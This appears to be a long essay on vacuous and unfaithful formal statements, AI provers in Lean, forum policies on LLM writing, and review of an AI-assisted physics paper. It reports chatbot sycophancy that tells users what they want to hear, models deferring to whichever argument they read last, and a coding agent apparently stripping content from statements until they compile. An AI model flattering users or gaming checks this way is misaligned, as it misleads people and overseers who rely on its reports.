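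*Lean-GAP*'s collection of algebra problems includes a formal statement that followed its textbook closely and was false. The textbook exercise says that for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power p^(n−2) doesn't leave remainder 1 when divided by p^n. The exercise needs n to be at least 2, but the textbook doesn't say so. An AI prover found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3. In Lean, 1 − 2 is 0 for natural numbers, so the expression becomes 4 to the power 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3.

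### Replacing the conclusion

*Beyond LLM Judge* introduces a mechanical test for contradictory assumptions. The test takes a theorem with a finished proof, replaces the conclusion with VacQ, an opaque proposition about which Lean has no information, and compiles the same proof again. An ordinary proof fails to compile because it proves the original conclusion, not VacQ. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the theorem's conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The monitoring theorem fails this test because its two-line proof works for any conclusion.

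The test grew out of the theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, whose contradictory hypotheses had not been exposed by translating the Lean statement back into English. The theorem concerns the complex zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The source lists them by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part, a small slip that made the hypotheses impossible to satisfy. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, x + iy and y + ix. Farther from the origin, one zero in each pair lies closer to the real axis and the other closer to the imaginary axis. The source's formula puts the hundredth zero near 20 + 0.07i, so its mirror image is near 0.07 + 20i. Farther out, the real parts of the mirror images get arbitrarily close to zero. A list of all the zeros by increasing real part therefore has no first entry, just as a list of the fractions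 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on cannot start with the smallest. Every other method in the comparison accepted the statement, including two language models acting as judges.

Chip designers ran into this problem in the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that determine whether a design meets a requirement in every state it can reach. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a requirement that every request eventually be followed by an acknowledgment. A system that never produces a request meets this requirement. Similarly, if a robot does nothing harmful during a trial, the claim that its monitor flags every harmful act is true of that trial, even if the monitor doesn't work.

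Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure reflects one laboratory's experience, but the people there were professionals checking products they meant to build.

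They proposed replacing part of the requirement and checking whether the result changed. For example, a requirement might say that an acknowledgment follows every request. If a system still passes when "an acknowledgment follows" becomes "something impossible follows", it never produced a request. The VacQ test uses the same idea, but contradictory assumptions in Lean make a theorem vacuous for every system, whereas a requirement that one hardware design passes vacuously may still be informative about another.

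Under the original definition of vacuity, adding irrelevant propositions to the description of a system could change a requirement from vacuous to non-vacuous. Thirteen years after the IBM report, Gurfinkel and Chechik proposed a definition without this flaw.

The VacQ test can miss a vacuous theorem because it checks only one proof. For example, we could add a third assumption to the monitoring theory, that a filter blocks every flagged act, and conclude that the filter blocks every harmful act. The natural proof uses only the first and third assumptions. This proof doesn't compile with VacQ as the conclusion, so the theorem passes the test. But no system satisfies all three assumptions, so the theorem is vacuous until someone deletes the second.

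False alarms are common as well. The vacuity checks in *Beyond LLM Judge* raised 12 flags on 617 statements from research-level projects, and only 4 of the flags identified real defects. The paper combines these checks with language-model judges and numerical tests. On 471 statements, mostly from the paper's own library, the combination accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. GPT-5.5 judging alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. But the combination flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5, so people have more to review.

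### How often formal statements go wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checkers over five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. The 13 released versions of these collections contain about 10,000 statements in total, and the checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something that might be zero, which Lean allows by defining 2/0 as 0. A mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses are contradictory, backs 398 of the findings.

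Neither number is an error rate. The audit counts different versions of the same collection separately, so one faulty problem can appear several times. Exactly half of the 398 are axioms in a single collection, ProverBench, statements that are assumed when they should be left for the prover to prove. The count also misses many faults, because these checkers can't detect a well-formed statement that means the wrong thing.

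Faulty formal statements can make test scores too low or too high. The audit corrected 20 problems whose formal versions were impossible to prove. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. A statement that is weaker than intended can raise scores instead. The AI prover Aristotle solved the formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the question Erdős meant to ask. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

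*Lean-GAP* shows how the faults vary by model. Six AI systems translated all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each file matched its exercise, and simple searches checked for eleven suspicious patterns.

| System | Exercises where at least one part compiled | Files judged faithful | Files judged vacuous | Statements with a suspicious pattern |
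|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 45.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 36.2% | 24.3% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 21.5% | 25.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 11.9% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 5.4% | 2.7% | 20.2% | 4.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5 with retries) | 95.5% | 51.2% | 4.6% | Not reported |

DeepSeek-R1's most common pattern was a theorem whose entire conclusion was "True", which accounted for 85 of its 129 matches. GPT-5 and Goedel more often wrote that there exists an x such that True, which looks more like mathematics but has no more content. Only GPT-5 defined a central concept as True, which it did 14 times.

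The most informative comparison is between GPT-5 and Codex, a coding agent that used the same model but received Lean's error messages and tried again until the file compiled or it ran out of attempts. With Codex, the share of exercises with a part that compiled more than doubled, but the share of files judged faithful rose by only six points, and the share judged vacuous doubled. One likely reason is that removing content from a statement is an easy way to remove an error message. *Lean-GAP* didn't calibrate its judge against experts, and these models are no longer new, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between compiling and being faithful.

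Porto found that such gaps are hard to close one at a time. Porto built a system that translates theorems from papers into Lean to check whether they are new, and at first it counted any file that compiled as a success. The first five files were all empty. Porto then required at least one substantive declaration, and got a file that defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as True. A stricter prompt produced a correct definition for the same paper but no theorem. Another file left a helper definition unfinished, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in the gap, and another stated only one direction of an "if and only if". When Porto compared seven of the compiled files with the original papers, four were faithful. Seven files are too few to establish a rate, but the sequence suggests why syntactic rules aren't enough. Each rule blocked one kind of empty file, and the next file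 was empty or incomplete in a different way.

### Guarding a real proof against vacuity

Daura Serrano and colleagues, who used language models extensively, took unusual care over this problem in their work on the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture. The conjecture says that the known examples of a certain family of curved spaces, called Wolf spaces, are the only ones. To support their proof for dimensions up to 56, they produced about 240,000 lines of Lean. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean projects build on, lacks much of the geometry they needed, so their formal theorem takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses and relies on about 500 new definitions.

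They regard vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out, and they describe two ways it could happen. There might be no space that satisfies their definitions, or one of the borrowed results might be false as formalized, which would make the theorem's hypotheses impossible to satisfy.

To look for such faults, Daura Serrano and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra agent attack their work while the code still relied on 48 borrowed results. For several hours, the agent tried either to refute one of these results or to prove the next case of the conjecture, which the team believed was out of reach. An easy proof of that case would have suggested that the hypotheses could prove anything. The agent found no such proof, but it did find two wrong hypotheses, one a mistranslation and the other a faithful copy of a false statement in the literature. After repairing both,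 the team proved borrowed results in Lean one by one until only 16 or 17 were left. This also helped to test the hypotheses, because a false one would have been hard to derive from Mathlib by normal-looking steps.

An agent's failure to find a contradiction is weaker evidence than an example would be, since the agent may not have searched long enough. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would prove that the definitions describe something, but Daura Serrano and colleagues haven't done this yet. They estimate that 40 to 50 of the definitions would take significant work to verify. They consider the formalization strong evidence, but not a replacement for their own analysis.

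### Two theorems about blowup

Fidelity is much easier to check for a famous conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean: every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. A reader who is satisfied with those lines and the definitions behind them can skip the other 17 million lines. But even a famous problem can have more than one formal statement.

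The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, along with a formal version in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, drew attention to the formal version. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blowup can also happen without an outside force.

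B(u, f) is the claim that a flow blows up if it starts in the smooth state u and is subject to the smooth force f. OpenAI proved B(u, f) for some u and f. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved B(u, 0) for some u. The second theorem implies the first, because zero is a smooth force, but the first doesn't imply the second, just as a robot that falls over when pushed may stand indefinitely if left alone.

Both theorems are faithful translations. Charles Fefferman's official wording of the prize problem allows anyone proving blowup to choose a smooth force, and anyone proving that flows always stay smooth to assume there is no force. But Liu says that mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier and that it is less interesting. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), would fit either theorem, so readers have to check the formal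 statement to see which one the proof establishes.

A Lean proof also doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that relies on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

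Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the main theorem is true either way. But anyone who reuses the four-derivative estimate can't cite the Lean file for it.

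They also prove that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can therefore handle every text, but people can still check a particular translation, as they themselves did with this estimate.

### When the definition is what people dispute

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, though no one has proved it. Alignment theorists often write the definition and the theorem together, and the usual objection is that the definition of "safe" or "seeks power" doesn't fit the systems people worry about. A machine-checked proof doesn't answer that objection. Lean would accept a proof of the stability theorem from the previous section, because misalignment does settle at d/k if overseers correct all of it at rate k. It would also accept Hutter's proof that AIXI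 is Pareto optimal, even though every other policy is too.

Dalrymple proposed proofs about a model of the world as a basis for safe AI. These proofs raise the same issue on a larger scale. A proof that a robot breaks no vases in a simulated house doesn't cover a vase that the simulation left out.

Formalizing an alignment theory is still worthwhile. If a paper makes one assumption on page 3 and another on page 20, both must be brought into the theorem before a proof can use them, so a reader sees them together. A term like "household harmony" must either be defined or appear explicitly as an unspecified property. The proof checker also flags an incomplete proof, so nobody has to find the gap by reading.

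Authors can also run the trivial-case test in Lean by proving two short theorems alongside the main one. The first gives an example of a system that satisfies all the assumptions, so the assumptions don't contradict each other. The second gives an example of a system that violates the definition, so the definition doesn't hold for every system. Both are easy to prove for "the monitor flags every harmful act", because a monitor that flags every act satisfies it, and one that flags nothing violates it if at least one act is harmful.

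The definition passes, but the first example shows another problem with it. A monitor that flags every act, including harmless ones, is useless in practice because its reviewers would soon stop reading the alarms. The definition needs a limit on false alarms, based on how many alarms a reviewer can handle in a day.

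## Judging a theory by how it was written

Trying out trivial cases or reading a Lean statement closely takes time, and people who receive AI-written theories get far more of them than they can test. Many readers therefore look first at who or what wrote the text. The best-documented example is LessWrong, a forum that publishes a lot of alignment theory.

In July 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that ten to twenty new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then put the average at about eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one. The lower figure puzzled Raemon, because the moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning and seemed to reject more than half of them for AI slop, though that impression may have mixed several kinds of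 submission. Part of the increase was probably specific to LessWrong, since another user asked several chatbots where to publish such a discovery and all of them suggested the site.

Eight months later, Raemon was seeing far fewer of these posts and more that were harder to judge. The new authors typically said they had spent months working with ChatGPT on machine-learning experiments. Their posts sounded plausible but usually didn't explain why the experiment would be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was real.

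### The sycophancy trap

LessWrong sometimes rejects a post because its author seems to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap", in which a large language model (LLM) tells people what they want to hear. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay written for such authors, explains how the trap works. A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts how a text will continue, which makes it very good at inferring things about the writer. Its developers then train it towards replies that people rate highly, so it learns to pick up what a particular user hopes to hear. If the user seems to be a serious researcher with a fundamental problem, the chatbot replies as an assistant would in a film about the researcher's great success. One typical result is a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

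According to the essay, a chatbot's enthusiasm is unrelated to the quality of the idea, so a paper written with its help reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help, because a critic that condemns everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything. This is probably too strong, since a model's plausibility ratings ranked the groups correctly in Jansen and colleagues' backtests of AI-written theories. But an author who has heard only praise for months has learned very little from it.

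### LessWrong's two policies

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from using AI text. Established users could write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, which is enough time to read them five times at 250 words a minute. A 5,000-word theory would take at least 100 minutes, plenty of time to test each definition on an idle robot.

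In practice, the rule about style mattered most. *New LessWrong Editor!*, the March 2026 post announcing the current policy, admits that this rule amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that moderators enforced it fairly consistently for new users but very inconsistently for everyone else.

The 2026 policy defines "LLM output" more carefully. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. It excludes code and text that a model only lightly edited. Authors must put LLM output in a block labelled with the model's name or in a collapsible section. A detector now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, whether the author is new or established, and the moderators decided to lower that threshold.

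The definition concerns wording, not ideas. If a model helps someone develop an argument and the person writes it up in their own words, the argument needs no label. One commenter disagreed, and cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than about whether it had written the sentences.

### Testimony and effort

The moderators justify the policy with TsviBT's argument from testimony in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that text does not "screen off" thought, meaning that what an author was thinking still matters to readers once they have the text, because they want to engage with the mind behind the words. TsviBT also holds that, as of 2025, a model's text has no such mind behind it.

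Suppose two papers state, in the same words, that a household robot is safe while its harmony score stays above 0.7. One author first tried 0.5 and found that a robot which broke a vase every day still passed. The other author took the number from a chatbot. Only the first author can tell a reader anything about why the threshold is 0.7.

The reason for the policy is that an author may not believe a sentence that someone or something else produced, and this holds whether or not models have minds. If a reader asks why the author is so confident, the author may have to admit that they aren't. Editing carries the same risk, since a model that smooths a sentence may change its meaning without the author noticing. For example, if it changes "some policies" to "policies" in the informal reading of a theorem, that reading will claim more than the theorem proves.

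Some commenters replied that people are bad at testimony too. They are, but a person who wrote a sentence at least had to choose it. One moderator argued that origin also matters because authors who publish a sentence implicitly vouch that it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern argues that writing a text should never take much less effort than reading it, because readers give their time in the belief that the author tried to make it worth reading. If a chatbot produces a 5,000-word framework in two minutes and 100 people spend 20 minutes each on it, they lose more than 33 hours in total. Gwern adds that anyone who wants a chatbot's opinion can ask for it themselves.

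Effort is also evidence of understanding. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Mills argues that human writing is evidence of human thinking, because it is immediately obvious when someone tries to write about something they don't understand well. For the same reason, polished notation was once a sign of careful work.

An exchange under one of Raemon's posts supports this, though it concerns only one comment. A user called Dagon argued that the site needed a measure of quality, not a filter for AI writing. Dagon included a second version of the comment, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written from a few fragments, and thought this method would have taken a tenth of the time. Raemon found the AI version empty because it recommended finding a signal of "epistemic quality", which was the problem everyone was already trying to solve. Dagon reread it and agreed. It had looked good enough at first glance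 that Dagon hadn't criticised it as they would their own writing. Dagon now thinks "is it substantially AI" is an acceptable stand-in for "is it low-quality", though probably not for long. Both versions came from the same person on the same topic, so the author's ability can't explain the difference.

### Labels, pauses and bans elsewhere

The Effective Altruism Forum, which also publishes work on AI safety, leaves more of the decision to readers. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some who had used AI only for research added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note saying they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026, a detector called Pangram has determined whether a post gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label before publishing and can dispute it. The moderators set the thresholds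 so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Unlike LessWrong, the forum doesn't reject posts because of the detector's result.

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a server for social science papers that haven't been through peer review, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Philip Cohen, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage people to submit such papers elsewhere, and give the staff time to write a policy. Because the pause was based on topic, it also kept out theories about AI that people had written by hand.

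The policy that followed, *AI Policy* (2026), forbids authors from using generated text verbatim and requires them to disclose permitted uses such as translation and copy-editing. It also excludes some papers whether a person or an AI wrote them, such as superficial "proposed framework" papers with big claims. Its warning signs for moderators include grand theories with "fanciful equations", implausible assumptions without evidence, and untestable claims without justification. engrXiv's *AI Policy* adapts these rules for engineering papers.

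A moderator can check for most of these signs without knowing who wrote the paper, and doing so is close to checking whether a theory predicts anything and whether its assumptions hold. But the moderator has to read carefully. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about reward hacking makes no prediction about any particular robot, and a hurried moderator might count that against it. SocArXiv accepts the risk of such mistakes. Cohen says that its moderators will rely on their own judgment and won't enter an arms race with machines. According to its policy, SocArXiv expects language models to learn the policy's rules in training and then produce papers that follow them to the letter.

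The preprint server arXiv allows the use of AI but penalizes carelessness with it. Under a rule that Thomas Dietterich announced in May 2026, authors face a one-year ban if their paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output, such as a leftover "would you like to make any changes?". They must then publish through a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return (TechSpot, 2026). Research described by The Next Web (2026) found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. But a paper with no such traces can still contain a vacuous theorem, because a vacuous theorem has no error for a moderator to find.

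### The case against judging by origin

eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* for people in the sycophancy trap, yet rejects origin as a test of an idea. When some readers mocked the very notion of using language models in science, eggsyntax replied that ideas are valid or invalid because of their content and how it corresponds with the world, not because of how someone generated them. That was in September 2025, and the case is much stronger now that OpenAI's model Astra has solved ten open problems in mathematics with proofs in Lean. A reader who dismissed all AI-written mathematics would have to dismiss those proofs as well.

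Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, objected that LessWrong's labels don't distinguish careful from careless use of AI. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. As he read the 2026 policy, he would have had to label several popular posts as AI output, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign that a post was slop they should ignore. He suggested a scale of AI involvement, or a statement that the author stands behind the content as firmly as if they had written it all themselves.

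The moderators replied that people, including many users with good reputations on the site, are surprisingly bad at judging whether such a declaration is true. They also told Nanda that his posts were fine, because dictation with light editing needed no label and the four posts he had linked all scored zero on the detector. This settled his case but showed how hard the rule is to apply from its text alone. The policy's footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited reads, "We'll know it when we see it."

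Other LessWrong users worried that the rule would lead scrupulous authors to give up a useful tool, while unscrupulous ones would keep using it and try to evade the detector. Someone who managed to produce good alignment research with AI agents would also have to persuade people to read a post with a label they associate with slop.

A commenter under *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* suspected confirmation bias in the belief that AI writing is bad. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-written posts are bad, and readers recognise 70 of those as AI-written but only two of the 20 good ones. Of the 72 posts they recognise, 97% are bad, so their experience exaggerates the problem. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply to Mills co-written with Claude, argues that one form of writing with AI is worth defending, without denying that the practice can go wrong.

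Gwern opposes a ban on AI and asks only that a person improve the text before posting it, by checking that the references exist and support the claims, fixing mistakes, and making sure that a model's edits are improvements. For a formal theory, a comparable improvement would be to apply the main definition to an idle robot and report the result. Readers can repeat that check, but they can't verify that an author spent 100 minutes on the text.

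### Which theories to read first

Knowing how a theory was written is most useful for deciding which theories to read first. Suppose one in five hand-written theories is substantive, compared with one in 50 AI-written ones, and each takes 20 minutes to assess. On average, a reader will then find one substantive theory every 100 minutes among the hand-written theories, but only one every nearly 17 hours among the AI-written ones. These figures are invented, but whenever the gap is large, a busy reader should start with the better group and might reasonably never reach the other.

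Once someone has tested a theory, though, its origin stops mattering for anything the test covered. A condition that every policy satisfies is vacuous no matter who proposed it. TsviBT's argument still applies to statements that readers can't check, such as an author's assurance that a definition handled twenty awkward cases correctly, but not to a proof that the reader or a proof checker has verified.

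LessWrong's definition of AI output therefore can't sort theories by substance, as a few cases show.

| Submission | Needs an AI label? | Substantive? |
|---|---|---|
| A person's informative theorem, with an explanation that a model wrote from notes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's vacuous theorem, explained in a person's own words | No | No |
| A model's vacuous theorem, posted as Lean code | No | No |
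| Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal | No | No |

That theorem doesn't distinguish AIXI from a robot that never moves, even though Hutter could have explained every line of it and had plainly worked hard on it. It would therefore satisfy both the argument from testimony and the argument from effort.

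## How well human and AI reviewers detect empty theory

LessWrong and SocArXiv restrict AI writing partly because their moderators can't test every theory they receive. Such rules would hardly be needed if readers could reliably spot an empty theory by reading it. Few experiments directly test whether they can. Most used abstracts or reports of experiments, so their results apply to formal theory only by analogy.

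### An equation with no meaning

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new field were too impressed by mathematics. To test this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who had a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. He showed them the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence describing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

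Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall gain is small compared with the variation between participants (a standard deviation of 21 points). The first row doesn't prove that scientists are immune to the effect, because with 69 people and this much variation, the true effect for that group could plausibly be anywhere between about −6 and +3. Eriksson also notes that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields.

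Experience reading research did not protect people from the effect. The equation impressed participants with over a hundred reports behind them no less than it impressed those with between 10 and 100. Knowing the subject may help more. Eriksson cites a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

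Most people who referee alignment theory have technical training, so an unrelated equation probably wouldn't impress them. But the symbols in an AI-written theory usually do refer to something in the theory, which makes them harder to dismiss. Unlike referees, Eriksson's participants spent only about five minutes on two abstracts and never saw a theorem. Even mathematically skilled readers can miss an empty theorem. AIXI's Pareto optimality was considered a merit from 2002 until 2015, when Leike and Hutter proved that the property was trivial.

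### A physics test that measured the wrong property

*Physics Letters B* published an AI-assisted theory paper that specialists had reviewed. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) asks whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. In a companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says the main idea came from GPT-5. The paper acknowledges AI models mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work, so a referee who relied on the acknowledgements wouldn't have known where the main idea came from.

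In quantum mechanics, an object called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes. Normally it doesn't depend on the state, which makes the theory linear, meaning that the sum of two solutions is another solution. In the 1980s, the physicist Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state.

Relativity allows observers to divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and their predictions must not depend on which division they use. GPT-5 suggested testing whether a theory meets this requirement by advancing the present slightly at one place and then at a distant one, and comparing the result with that of the opposite order. If the resulting states differ, the theory fails the test.

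Hsu applied the test to three nonlinear theories. In the first, which is local, the extra term at each point depends on the average value of some quantity at that point. In the second, it depends on averages at other points too. In the third, proposed by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, it depends on averages at earlier times, at places from which light could have reached the point. The second and third theories fail. The first passes if operations at distant places give the same result in either order, a condition called microcausality. Hsu argued that nonlinear theories can't maintain this condition, so the first fails as well.

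Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, tried the same test on ordinary linear theories with the same three structures.

| Structure | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Depends on distant points | Fails | Fails |
| Depends on distant points in the past | Fails | Fails |

The two columns are identical, so the test detects whether a theory is local but not whether it is linear. Oppenheim adds that the nonlinear theory in the top row does conflict with relativity, for a reason that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified 35 years ago. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian has a term proportional to his particle's average spin. Before any measurement, the average is zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle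 and finds it pointing up, Bob's points down, its average is −1, and the term immediately becomes nonzero, however far away he is. The test doesn't detect this conflict because it includes no measurement on entangled particles.

The test isn't vacuous, since it excludes two of the three theories, but its informal interpretation is faulty. Hsu presented it as a test of nonlinear theories, but it would have given the same verdicts if all three had been linear.

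Other physicists disagreed about how bad this was. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, accepted Oppenheim's point but thought the test might still be useful for ruling out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, and said the idea would have been impressive from a graduate student. Kajuri also noted that GPT-5 had not connected the test to a 1994 result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which showed that the formalism behind it generally breaks down over large changes in how spacetime is divided.

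In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), Diósi disputed the argument about microcausality. He argued that once the starting state is fixed, the nonlinear evolution acts on operators in the ordinary way and preserves microcausality. In September he published a general proof for theories that depend on the state through averages, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026). Oppenheim holds that the local nonlinear theory violates relativity's symmetry, while Diósi holds that it respects the symmetry even though measurements on entangled particles would allow signals faster than light.

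Hsu replied to two of the objections. In a comment under Oppenheim's blog post, he pointed out that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new test and suggested that the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also defended looking at an old question with newer tools. The comment doesn't address the comparison with linear theories. He replied to Kajuri that the 1994 result concerns large changes, whereas his conditions concern infinitesimal ones and could fail separately.

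### How the paper passed review

Before submitting the paper, Hsu had AI models check each other's work. On his podcast, Manifold, he describes telling a second model that it was a world-class theoretical physicist and asking it to review every equation and step of reasoning for errors. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max for most of the checking, and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek and Grok for the final rounds. A line-by-line check is a poor way to discover that a correctly derived test measures the wrong property. Hsu's checks also missed the doubtful step about microcausality.

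The chapter list for the Manifold episode *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* calls Kaplan and Rajendran's theory a "referee-driven test case", which suggests that the journal's referees asked for more evidence. The request was sensible, but it only added another nonlinear theory that depends on distant points. A linear theory that depends on distant points would have failed too, which would have exposed the problem.

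Oppenheim, a specialist who was already critical of the paper, also missed its main fault at first. The original version of his post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), said he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, only unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had already settled the question. He added a correction on 7 December after looking more closely.

Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them found the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 did notice that the paper made no new contribution. Gemini praised it as a breakthrough, then changed its verdict when Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. Something similar happened with a paper in *Nature* that he and his colleagues had criticised. A model couldn't find the mistakes even after he told it there were at least two, but agreed the paper was fatally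 flawed as soon as it read the critique. If a model agrees with whichever argument it read last, its agreement is no evidence that the argument is right. These were informal trials on a handful of papers, using models that are now a year old.

Hsu had warned that non-experts using AI in frontier research would probably produce a lot of "subtly incorrect output", but in this case the user was an expert. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematician Peter Woit argued that the field had no mechanism for recognising worthless theory even before AI. One paper can't establish that, because it doesn't show how often referees miss flaws. Measuring this rate would require knowing how many flawed papers the same referees rejected, and how many flawed papers written without AI they accepted.

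### Signs that a program can count

In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of slop that a program could measure. They collected 390 AI-generated papers, mostly in computer science. Of these, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments and writes up the results, and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a venue for AI-written research. They paired each with a human-written paper of the same type on the same problem. A method succeeded on a pair if it ranked the AI-generated paper worse, so guessing would succeed half the time.

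| Method | What it looks for | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Method diagrams cluttered with results or experimental details | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | Citations not compared with or related to other work | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | Result tables with no concrete example anywhere in the paper | 76.4% |
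| Macro redundancy | Sentences that largely repeat an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | Claims in the introduction that nothing earlier leads up to | 58.6% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% |
| Binoculars | Statistical traces of AI text | 68.7% |
| CycleReviewer | An AI reviewer's overall rating | 68.5% |
| AI Scientist reviewer | An AI reviewer's overall rating | 61.5% |

The best of the six measures is whether other parts of the paper refer to a table or section, but an author could refer to a vacuous theorem in every section. The argument graph, which is the measure closest to the reasoning itself, did barely better than guessing. None of the six would detect that a definition holds for every policy.

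Ranking a pair is also easier than judging a single paper. A threshold for missing cross-references that wrongly flags 5% of human-written papers catches 65% of AI-generated ones. Among 1,000 papers, 100 of them AI-generated, it would flag 65 AI-generated papers and 45 human-written ones, so about four in ten flags would be wrong.

All the human-written papers in the comparison had been accepted at leading venues, but the AI-generated ones hadn't been through the same selection. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore be due to polish rather than to whether a human or an AI wrote the papers.

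Oh and colleagues labelled each paper by how it was produced, not by whether it was vacuous. Suppose a journal receives 50 AI-written theories and 50 written by people, and 20 in each group are vacuous. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag the 50 AI-written theories, of which 40% are vacuous, the same share as among the theories it passed. If 40 of the AI-written theories were vacuous instead, the detector would help an editor decide what to read first, but it would still flag ten sound theories and pass 20 vacuous ones.

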